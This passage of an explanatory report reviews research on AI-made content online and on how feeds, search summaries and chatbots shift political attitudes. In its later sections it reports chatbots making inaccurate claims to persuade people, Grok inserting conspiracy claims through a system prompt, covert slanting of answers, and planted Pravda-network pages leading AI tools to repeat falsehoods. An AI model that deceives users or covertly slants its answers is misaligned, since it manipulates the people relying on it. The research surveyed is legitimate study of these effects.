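AI authorship alone did not cause the collapse. In one set of simulations, nearly 40% of the original pages were AI-made, yet only about 3% of questions had collapsed at the start. In a closer analysis, models cited 38.9% of the articles based on their own answers, compared with 9.4% of the AI-made originals and 7.4% of the human-written originals. After the researchers adjusted for quality, models were still 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article based on their own answers, while AI authorship in general made no difference.

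The simulations leave out much of what could slow the loop, such as new human-written pages and changes to companies' ranking software. As Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out, they do not prove that real AI search is collapsing, and Graphite has a commercial stake in the subject. AI tools cite AI-made pages, and they cited more of them in 2026 than before. But nobody has measured how many of those pages began as chatbot answers, or whether real answers have become less varied.

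### Rules on other platforms

Google mostly links to pages on other companies' sites, while music, video and image platforms host the files themselves and can make stricter rules.

| Platform | Rule and date announced | What the platform has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | No advertising income for mass-produced or repetitive videos, AI-made or not (July 2025) | Repetition across a channel |
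| Spotify | Removes unauthorised imitations of artists' voices and stops recommending spam, but does not penalise AI use as such (September 2025) | Imitation and bulk uploading |
| Deezer | Keeps AI-made tracks out of recommendations and does not pay for fraudulent plays (2025) | Traces of song generators, and bots |
| Pinterest | Lets users ask for fewer AI-made images in some categories (October 2025) | Data attached to the file, and visual signs of AI |
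| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI (January 2026) | Authorship, partly through users' reports |

YouTube and Spotify target behaviour rather than the use of AI, so a popular AI-made song or video can earn money like any other. Kapwing counted popular AI slop channels three months after YouTube's payment rule took effect, but it estimated their income from views, so its figures do not show whether YouTube was paying them.

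Another Spotify rule affects mass uploads without requiring the company to identify AI. Since 2024, Spotify has paid no royalties on a track until it reaches 1,000 plays in a year. The fraudster in the earlier example, whose bots played each song 500 times a month, would earn nothing from the first month alone. The rule also takes income from human musicians with few listeners, and a fraudster can get around it by playing fewer songs more often, though that is easier to spot.

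Bandcamp's ban is the strictest rule but also among the hardest to enforce. Detectors miss songs from some generators, and it is unclear whether "substantially" covers a human singer with an AI-made backing track. Pinterest lets users choose to see fewer AI-made images, so a mistake does less harm, but people who never change the setting see as many as before.

### What platforms gain from AI-made content

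The companies that limit AI-made content often profit from it too. Google sells access to its Gemini models and also ranks pages written with them. In January 2026, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI videos and, in the same letter, promoted new tools for making videos with AI. Meta has built a feed that shows only AI-made videos.

Google also puts AI text on its own pages. The analytics company Marfeel found in December 2025 that AI summaries made up 51% of the Discover feed in the United States, Brazil and Mexico, according to PPC Land. In June 2026 Google began to replace some publishers' links in Discover with AI-written posts that summarise several related stories, according to *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026). The AI-made share of what people read in Discover can therefore rise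 even while a spam filter removes AI-made articles from it.

Google also lets users choose preferred sources, and its *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* describes how AI Overviews and AI Mode now highlight links to them. This helps established publishers without requiring Google to detect AI-made content, but only if people click the links, and few people click links in Overviews.

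A platform's incentives also depend on how it makes money. A streaming service that pays musicians a fixed share of its revenue doesn't save anything when an outsider's AI-made song replaces a human one, because it still pays out the same share. It would save money if it owned the AI-made songs. A video platform that takes a cut of advertising revenue earns as much from an AI-made clip as from a human-made one if people watch both for the same length of time. It therefore has little reason to remove AI-made clips unless they drive viewers or advertisers away.

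The counter-argument that platforms will resist therefore holds for spam and fraud, but is much weaker for AI-made content in general. Ranking seems to have kept AI-made articles on Google and AI-made music on Deezer well below their share of supply. But most of the rules target low quality, repetition or deception, and AI-made work will break them less often as models improve. The two companies that act on AI authorship itself have unusual reasons: Deezer sells an AI detector, and Bandcamp depends on fans who want to pay musicians directly.

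## How algorithmically chosen media changes attitudes

Ranking and payment rules affect which AI-made items reach an audience. Researchers have tested how far the things people see on television, in search results and in social media feeds change their attitudes.

A ranking algorithm can influence opinion through what it shows. Someone whose feed is full of shoplifting videos may come to consider crime a bigger problem than schools, even if every video is genuine. The algorithm can also repeat a claim until it feels familiar, or put one side's case at the top, where most people look first. And it affects whom people hear from, which matters because an activist and a news agency will usually describe the same court case differently.

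An algorithm that selects posts only for their popularity can change the political mix of a feed without anyone intending it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that X's algorithm chose for people with those they would have seen in a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average.

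### The persuasion rate

A change in votes is hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the message and how many already agreed with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field studies, therefore use the *persuasion rate*. This is the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who received it and were not already persuaded:

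*f* = (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀)

T is the treatment group, which had more access to the message, and C is the control group. *e*T and *e*C are the shares of each group that received the message. *y*T and *y*C are the shares that did what it urged, such as voting for a party, and *y*₀ is the share that would have done so with no message. Researchers can rarely observe *y*₀, so they usually substitute *y*C.

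Suppose a new television channel supports one party. In towns that carry it, 60% of people watch it, compared with 10% elsewhere, and the party's vote is 2 points higher. Half of all voters would have supported the party anyway. The persuasion rate is then:

*f* = 0.02 / 0.50 × 1 / (1 − 0.50) = 0.08

So the channel won over 8% of the viewers who were still open to persuasion, four times what the 2-point change might suggest.

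The formula assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone it could persuade. Audiences choose what to watch, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate. The formula is still useful for rough comparisons. In one American election that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, a canvasser's visit persuaded about 16% of would-be non-voters to vote, and a few posted cards persuaded about 1%.

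### Fox News

Television is a good benchmark for feeds because editors choose what a channel shows, every viewer gets the same programmes, and researchers can sometimes find places that received a channel earlier than others for reasons unrelated to politics.

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, and by 2000 a fifth of American towns with cable had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox News. The two groups had similar voting trends before the channel existed, so it is unlikely that cable companies were just adding Fox News in towns that were already turning Republican.

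Fox News gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide, which the two economists think was probably enough to decide a very close election. Some of those votes came from higher turnout, so not all of them required changing someone's mind. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox News hardly covered, which suggests a general shift to the right as well as a better opinion of one candidate.

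The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, if viewers include everyone who remembered watching the channel in the past week. Counting only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch raises the rate to 11% to 28%, because the same number of extra votes is divided by a much smaller audience. Studies of feeds will have the same problem, since "exposure" can mean anything from reading a post to scrolling past it.

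The effect was no smaller by 2004. Using other data, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found an effect of about the same size in 2000 and found that it grew up to 2008, as Fox News gained viewers and moved further to the right. They identified the effect from the channel's position in the cable line-up, because people watch a channel more if it comes earlier. Among viewers who watched Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week because of its earlier position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. So even on television, the order of the options influenced what people watched and how they voted.

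### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed what individual people watched, rather than inferring persuasion from town-level votes as the Fox News study did. In 2020 they used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox News viewers who hardly ever watched its more liberal rival, CNN. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that 763 of these viewers agreed to take part, and that they watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week.

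The researchers randomly chose about 40% of the participants and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, from 31 August to 25 September. To get paid, participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes. The researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that people answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average. Participants watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

Three days after the payments ended, their beliefs differed from the control group's mainly on subjects the two networks had covered differently. They were 7 points more likely to support voting by post and 6 points less likely to think Joe Biden would end police funding, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They were also 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers if Biden won, according to a Bloomberg column quoted in Columbia Journalism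 Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

Deeper political loyalties barely changed. Ratings of Donald Trump fell by only 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers found no effect on voting or party identification. Attitudes to race, climate change and policing also stayed about the same. Broockman and Kalla think CNN influenced people mostly by reporting things that Fox News had left out. They found that CNN left things out too.

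Two months later most of the participants had gone back to Fox News and to their earlier opinions. The effect lasted for years in the Fox News study, but the towns that got the channel kept it. Both results fit the idea that a slanted source changes opinions for as long as people keep using it.

### Entertainment television in Italy

Programmes without political content can still have political effects. In the early 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up Mediaset, a network of commercial channels that showed soap operas, cartoons, quizzes and sport. The network had no news programmes until 1991, and Berlusconi did not enter politics until late 1993.

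Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places within the same area of Italy where hills happened to block or let through the signal from Mediaset's 1,710 transmitters in 1985, when about half of Italians could get a good signal. In 1994, the vote share of Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, was about 1 percentage point higher in municipalities with early access. The difference persisted through five elections, until 2008. Nearly the whole country had been able to watch Mediaset since 1990, so the estimate captures only the effect of getting the channels a few years earlier.

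The effect was close to 10 points among people who first had access before age 10 or at 55 or older, the groups who watched the most television. The reasons seem to differ between the two groups. Those who had early access as children did worse as adults on tests of literacy and numeracy, took less interest in politics and were less likely to join voluntary associations. Forza Italia did well with less educated voters, and Berlusconi used simpler language than other politicians. The older viewers became attached to the channels and later watched their news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi.

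In 2013 the advantage for Berlusconi's party disappeared, and the same municipalities gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. This supports the idea that the early programmes made people more receptive to populists in general. But the election came long after those programmes, which leaves more room for other explanations. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) puts more weight on the values and worldviews that the programmes conveyed than on their low quality.

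### The order of search results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on search order in 2015. They gave undecided voters a mock search engine that returned real web pages about two candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw those favouring the first candidate at the top, another saw those favouring the second, and a control group saw a mixture. Across five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, a biased order could raise support for the favoured candidate by 20% or more.

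That figure is relative to the favoured candidate's initial support. If 50 people in 100 supported the candidate before searching, 60 would afterwards. Ten of the other 50 would have changed sides, so the persuasion rate would also be 20%, well above the 3% to 8% for Fox News's wider audience.

In 2017 Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the online experiment and found a shift of 39%, close to the original 37%. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the two candidates.

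A 2021 experiment by Tim Draws and colleagues found that the order of search results made no difference to how far people's attitudes changed. Participants had mild opinions on a debated topic and saw results that were balanced overall but in a more or less biased order. They seemed to move towards whichever view was more common among the pages they opened. If that is right, order matters mainly when it determines what people read, so it has little effect on someone who reads the whole list.

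The effect is probably smaller in real searches than in these experiments. In four of Epstein and Robertson's five experiments, Americans judged candidates in an Australian election, about whom they presumably knew very little. In a real campaign, voters have heard of the candidates, get information from many other sources and choose their own queries. The fifth experiment tested Indian voters during a national election and found a smaller shift, but it still relied on a mock search engine and a single session.

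It is also unclear how often real search results favour one side so consistently. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of Google and YouTube have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which an algorithm shows people only views they already hold. A better test would reorder people's own search results for several weeks, with a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used to hide AI Overviews.

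### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 presidential election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users who agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some of these users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. The researchers expected this to reduce *affective polarization*, or hostility towards the other party and its supporters, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. They also expected people to disagree less on issues and to learn less about the campaign.

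People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uvncivil language. But after three months, the researchers detected no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other important attitudes. Companion experiments on Facebook that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

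The dispute about the main study is over how Facebook's algorithm was working at the time. From about the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed to limit false stories about the election, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes reduced misinformation by at least 24% in the study's control group, which still had the ranked feed. Meta had reversed the changes by March 2021.

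The study therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the ranked feed that had unusually little misinformation. Readers could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation, when it may have done so only for a few months. The criticism is less damaging to the finding on attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they believed. But it means the experiment could have missed an effect of Facebook's ordinary algorithm on attitudes.

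### Moving hostile posts on X

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, instead changed the position of one kind of post. The study later appeared in *Science*.

The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed on X before it appeared. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

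The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. For some participants, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. For others, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

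| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The change in warmth was small, about 2 degrees on a 100-point scale, but Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the United States as a whole has typically taken three years to change that much. The effects on anger and sadness had gone by the final survey, the day after the experiment. Because there was no later survey, nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that day.

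Oddly, the two changes had effects of similar size. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, which would include about 17 hostile ones. The first change removed about 15 of these, and the second added about four. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, the first change should have had almost four times the effect of the second. The margins of error are too wide to rule that out, since the true effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first change and from 0.2 to 4.8 for the second.

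About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes also had no significant effect on how long people spent on the platform or how often they liked and reshared posts. A platform could apparently make its users a little less hostile without losing much business, though a larger study might find a small loss.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

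Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some were already using their assigned feed and the rest had to switch, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of starting and stopping use of the algorithm.

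Starting to use it moved people's opinions to the right:

| Share of people who had been using the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

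They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. But they did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans, and they felt no more hostile to the other party. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

The first row allows a rough comparison with television. If everyone had used the feed they were assigned, the persuasion rate would be about 7% (0.055 / 0.804). But about 15% of participants admitted they had not. If that share was the same in both groups, the difference in exposure was about 70 percentage points and the persuasion rate was about 10%. This is similar to the estimates for Fox News, though it is for an opinion given in a survey, not a vote.

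People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm affects whom people follow. It had introduced users to conservative activists, and many kept following them after moving to the chronological feed, so they still saw the activists' posts. The researchers estimate that, in a chronological feed, people who had been switched to the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

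This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. Fewer people started following a conservative account than changed their opinions, so follows may explain only part of the change. The 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, better educated and keener on serious news than the rest. Reweighting the results to allow for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also have differed in ways that nobody measured.

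### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility to the other party | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up, X, 2024 | 7 days | Changed by about 2 points | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change | Moved to the right |
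| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

Longer experiments did not find larger effects. The shortest one changed people's feelings towards the other party, while the longest had no detectable effect. The type of feed people used beforehand seems to matter more than an experiment's length. Both experiments that switched an algorithm off found no change in attitudes, as one would expect if years of ranked feeds had already shaped people's opinions and the accounts they followed.

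Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether are consistent with this. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which giving up Facebook in 2018 made people less polarized. In another, giving it up before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the standard its researchers had set in advance. Unlike people who switch to a chronological feed, people who leave Facebook also stop seeing the accounts they follow there.

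Results also depend on which attitude a study measures. Opinions about a war or a court case can change within weeks as new facts and arguments appear, while people may keep the same party for life. In a University of St.Gallen summary of the X experiment, the researchers suggest that political identity may take much longer to shift than an experiment of a few weeks allows. Consistent with this, the Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study changed their beliefs about the news but not their party. Hostility to the other party did change when Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts that expressed it, so shifting it may just take a more concentrated change than replacing one general feed with another.

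Platforms and periods differ too. X attracts people who want political news, and Elon Musk, its owner since 2022, has strong political views. However, an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, so the tilt did not begin with Musk. In late 2020, Facebook was running emergency measures during an election, when most voters had already made up their minds. Companies can also change an algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone.

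All the feed experiments change one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same. The participant's friends still see and talk about the old mix of posts, and politicians and newspapers keep writing for the old algorithm. The Fox News study largely avoids this limit because whole towns got the channel, so the effect on votes included whatever viewers passed on to their neighbours. Changing a platform's algorithm for everybody could have a larger effect for the same reason, and could also change what people post. But the effect might be smaller if opponents noticed and responded, for example with advertisements.

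### Who made the content

None of these studies tests whether it matters that a machine made the content. The researchers varied which channel people watched, which posts they saw or the order of a list. Some posts on X in 2023 and 2024 were presumably AI-made, but the researchers did not vary how many. To isolate the effect of AI authorship, an experiment would need two feeds with the same subjects, slant and order, one written by people and the other by a model.

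Without such a test, the studies support only a conditional conclusion. If AI-made items have the same mix of subjects and opinions as the human-made items they replace, the studies give no reason to expect attitudes to change. If the mix differs, attitudes could shift by a few points, as they did when X's algorithm showed users more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations. This could happen even if nobody intended to persuade, because items on some subjects are cheaper to produce.

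Most of the AI-made songs, novels and short videos described earlier are entertainment with no obvious political message, so the closest precedent may be Italian television. Its political effects became visible only when Berlusconi stood for election, about a decade after the channels spread. The longest of the feed experiments lasted three months, so they may have been too short to detect a similar effect.

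## How AI-written messages and AI answers change attitudes

Some studies, unlike the feed experiments, have tested AI-made persuasion directly. An AI can write a message for someone to read, argue with them in a conversation, summarise their search results, or suggest words while they write.

### Single messages

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments from late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short message in favour of it, then rated their support again. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote some of the messages, and ordinary people wrote others. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

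| Policy | Shift from AI-written message | Shift from human-written message |
|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Assault weapons ban | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| One of four others, such as a carbon tax | +3.2 | Not tested |

The differences between the effects of AI-written and human-written messages on attitudes were small enough to be due to chance. In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of the people who read an AI-written message thought a human had written it.

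Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4's messages on divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, who are a harder comparison than ordinary people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 people. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), which is indistinguishable from zero. However, results varied a lot between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so newer models are not included.

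These results suggest that replacing human-written messages with AI-written ones that argue for the same things would hardly change attitudes. But text that costs little to produce can still help a propagandist. DC Weekly, a site with links to Russia, posed as an American news outlet and listed journalists who did not exist. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some rewrites accidentally included notes about the model's instructions, such as to take a cynical tone towards NATO.

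*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch, on a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten copied and ten rewritten ones. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

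The articles that spread furthest were invented stories, not rewritten news. The operators used DC Weekly to plant more than a dozen of them, including one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly helped the site look genuine. It could do that even if hardly anyone read it, so the exposure share would understate its value to the operators.

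### Conversations

Unlike a fixed message, a chatbot can respond to a person's own objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 moved people's agreement by about 10.5 points out of 100 in conversation and by about 7 points with a 200-word message. The message's effect was roughly twice what Bai and colleagues found, perhaps because the model was newer, although the countries and issues also differed.

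The advantage of conversation does not appear in every study. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

When the researchers in the British study contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies they compared, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the participant added only about 0.4 points in total.

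The models that made the most claims tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Conversations with that combination contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

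The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during the 2024 presidential election in the United States, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelics. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Across the experiments, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

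In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, see this as a sign that a model's knowledge can be uneven, so it may mislead people even when it is told to be truthful. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

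### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had more skill and stronger incentives than ordinary volunteers. The debaters in the study had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000.

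| Persuader | Shift in agreement (0–100), compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13–14 |

(The AI figures come from adding the reported gaps to the human results.)

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This may also help explain why AI did no better than people in the studies of single messages, where it had less room to make many claims.

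The study also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

### Slanted search summaries

People usually see an AI Overview when they are looking for information. In *AI summaries in online search influence users’ attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each topic had 12 results, of which four emphasised benefits, four emphasised harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

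The summaries contained only information already in the results, so any effect came from what they included and emphasised. Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.40. Each shift is equivalent to about 8 points on a 0–100 scale. Only summaries of harms had a detectable effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

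Participants could not open the links, and they answered the questions straight after seeing the page. Most people have weaker views on sweeteners than on abortion or immigration, so a slanted summary of a political issue might change attitudes less.

Real summaries may be less slanted than the ones in the experiment. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) examines 41,331 summaries that Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser produced from American news articles, and finds that they were broadly accurate and reduced political bias. An AI has more scope to introduce a slant when it chooses sources for an answer than when it summarises one article. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) uses 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and reports that AI search cited fewer left-leaning sources than traditional search, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. It also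 cited fewer highly credible sources.

Readers could correct for a slant by checking the cited sources, but they rarely click on them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to Google pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Making the sources more prominent may not help much. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of displaying sources with 394 people. More visible sources led people to hover over them more often, but people rarely clicked in any version.

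*The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers included links, even when the links were incorrect or the AI had invented them.

### Writing assistants

An AI can also influence people by completing their sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), participants wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions changed both what participants wrote and what they later said they believed.

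Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, according to the study's abstract, reposted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The AI's writing suggestions had a stronger effect than reading arguments for the same view, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people partly persuade themselves when they write an opinion.

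Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that participants did not notice their opinions had shifted, and that telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

Warnings seem to work better for chatbot conversations than for autocomplete. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tests a general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive when people had read that it might lean towards one political side. People who expect a biased argument can look for its weak points. That may be harder with autocomplete, because people who accept a suggestion see it as part of their own argument.

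### Who can set the slant

A company can slant a model it develops by choosing the training data and which answers to reward. The slant can also be accidental, as the uneven accuracy in Lin and colleagues' experiments suggests.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can slant the model's answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite this to show why people worry about such control, and note that a company could slant answers much more subtly.

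Campaigns and governments can build a persuasive chatbot without a leading AI company's help. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small, freely available Llama model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the chatbot's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

People outside an AI company can also influence its chatbot by publishing pages for it to retrieve. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, report that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. The questions were about claims the network had spread, and the rate for ordinary questions would be far lower. Companies have also changed their models and search tools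 since then.

About 16% of the cited pages in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit were AI-made, but that share does not measure planting either, because most AI-made pages may have no political purpose. The two researchers do point to a possible weakness, which is that reputable news sites are more likely than sites with misinformation to block AI crawlers. If AI tools can't retrieve the reputable account of an event, a planted one has less competition.

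Political campaigns are also becoming interested in generative engine optimisation. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring how much such optimisation affects candidates' visibility.

### From an experiment to a population

Experiments measure what happens to people who see a message, usually within minutes. The effect on average opinion in a whole population also depends on how many people see it and how long the effect lasts:

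change in average opinion = share reached × shift among those reached × fraction of the shift that remains

If 1% of people see a message that moves them by 10 points, the average across all people moves by 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the British study, that shift falls to 0.04 points. Rival campaigns may also cancel some of each other's effects. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that information in political messages reliably persuades people, yet the average effect of an American campaign is often zero.

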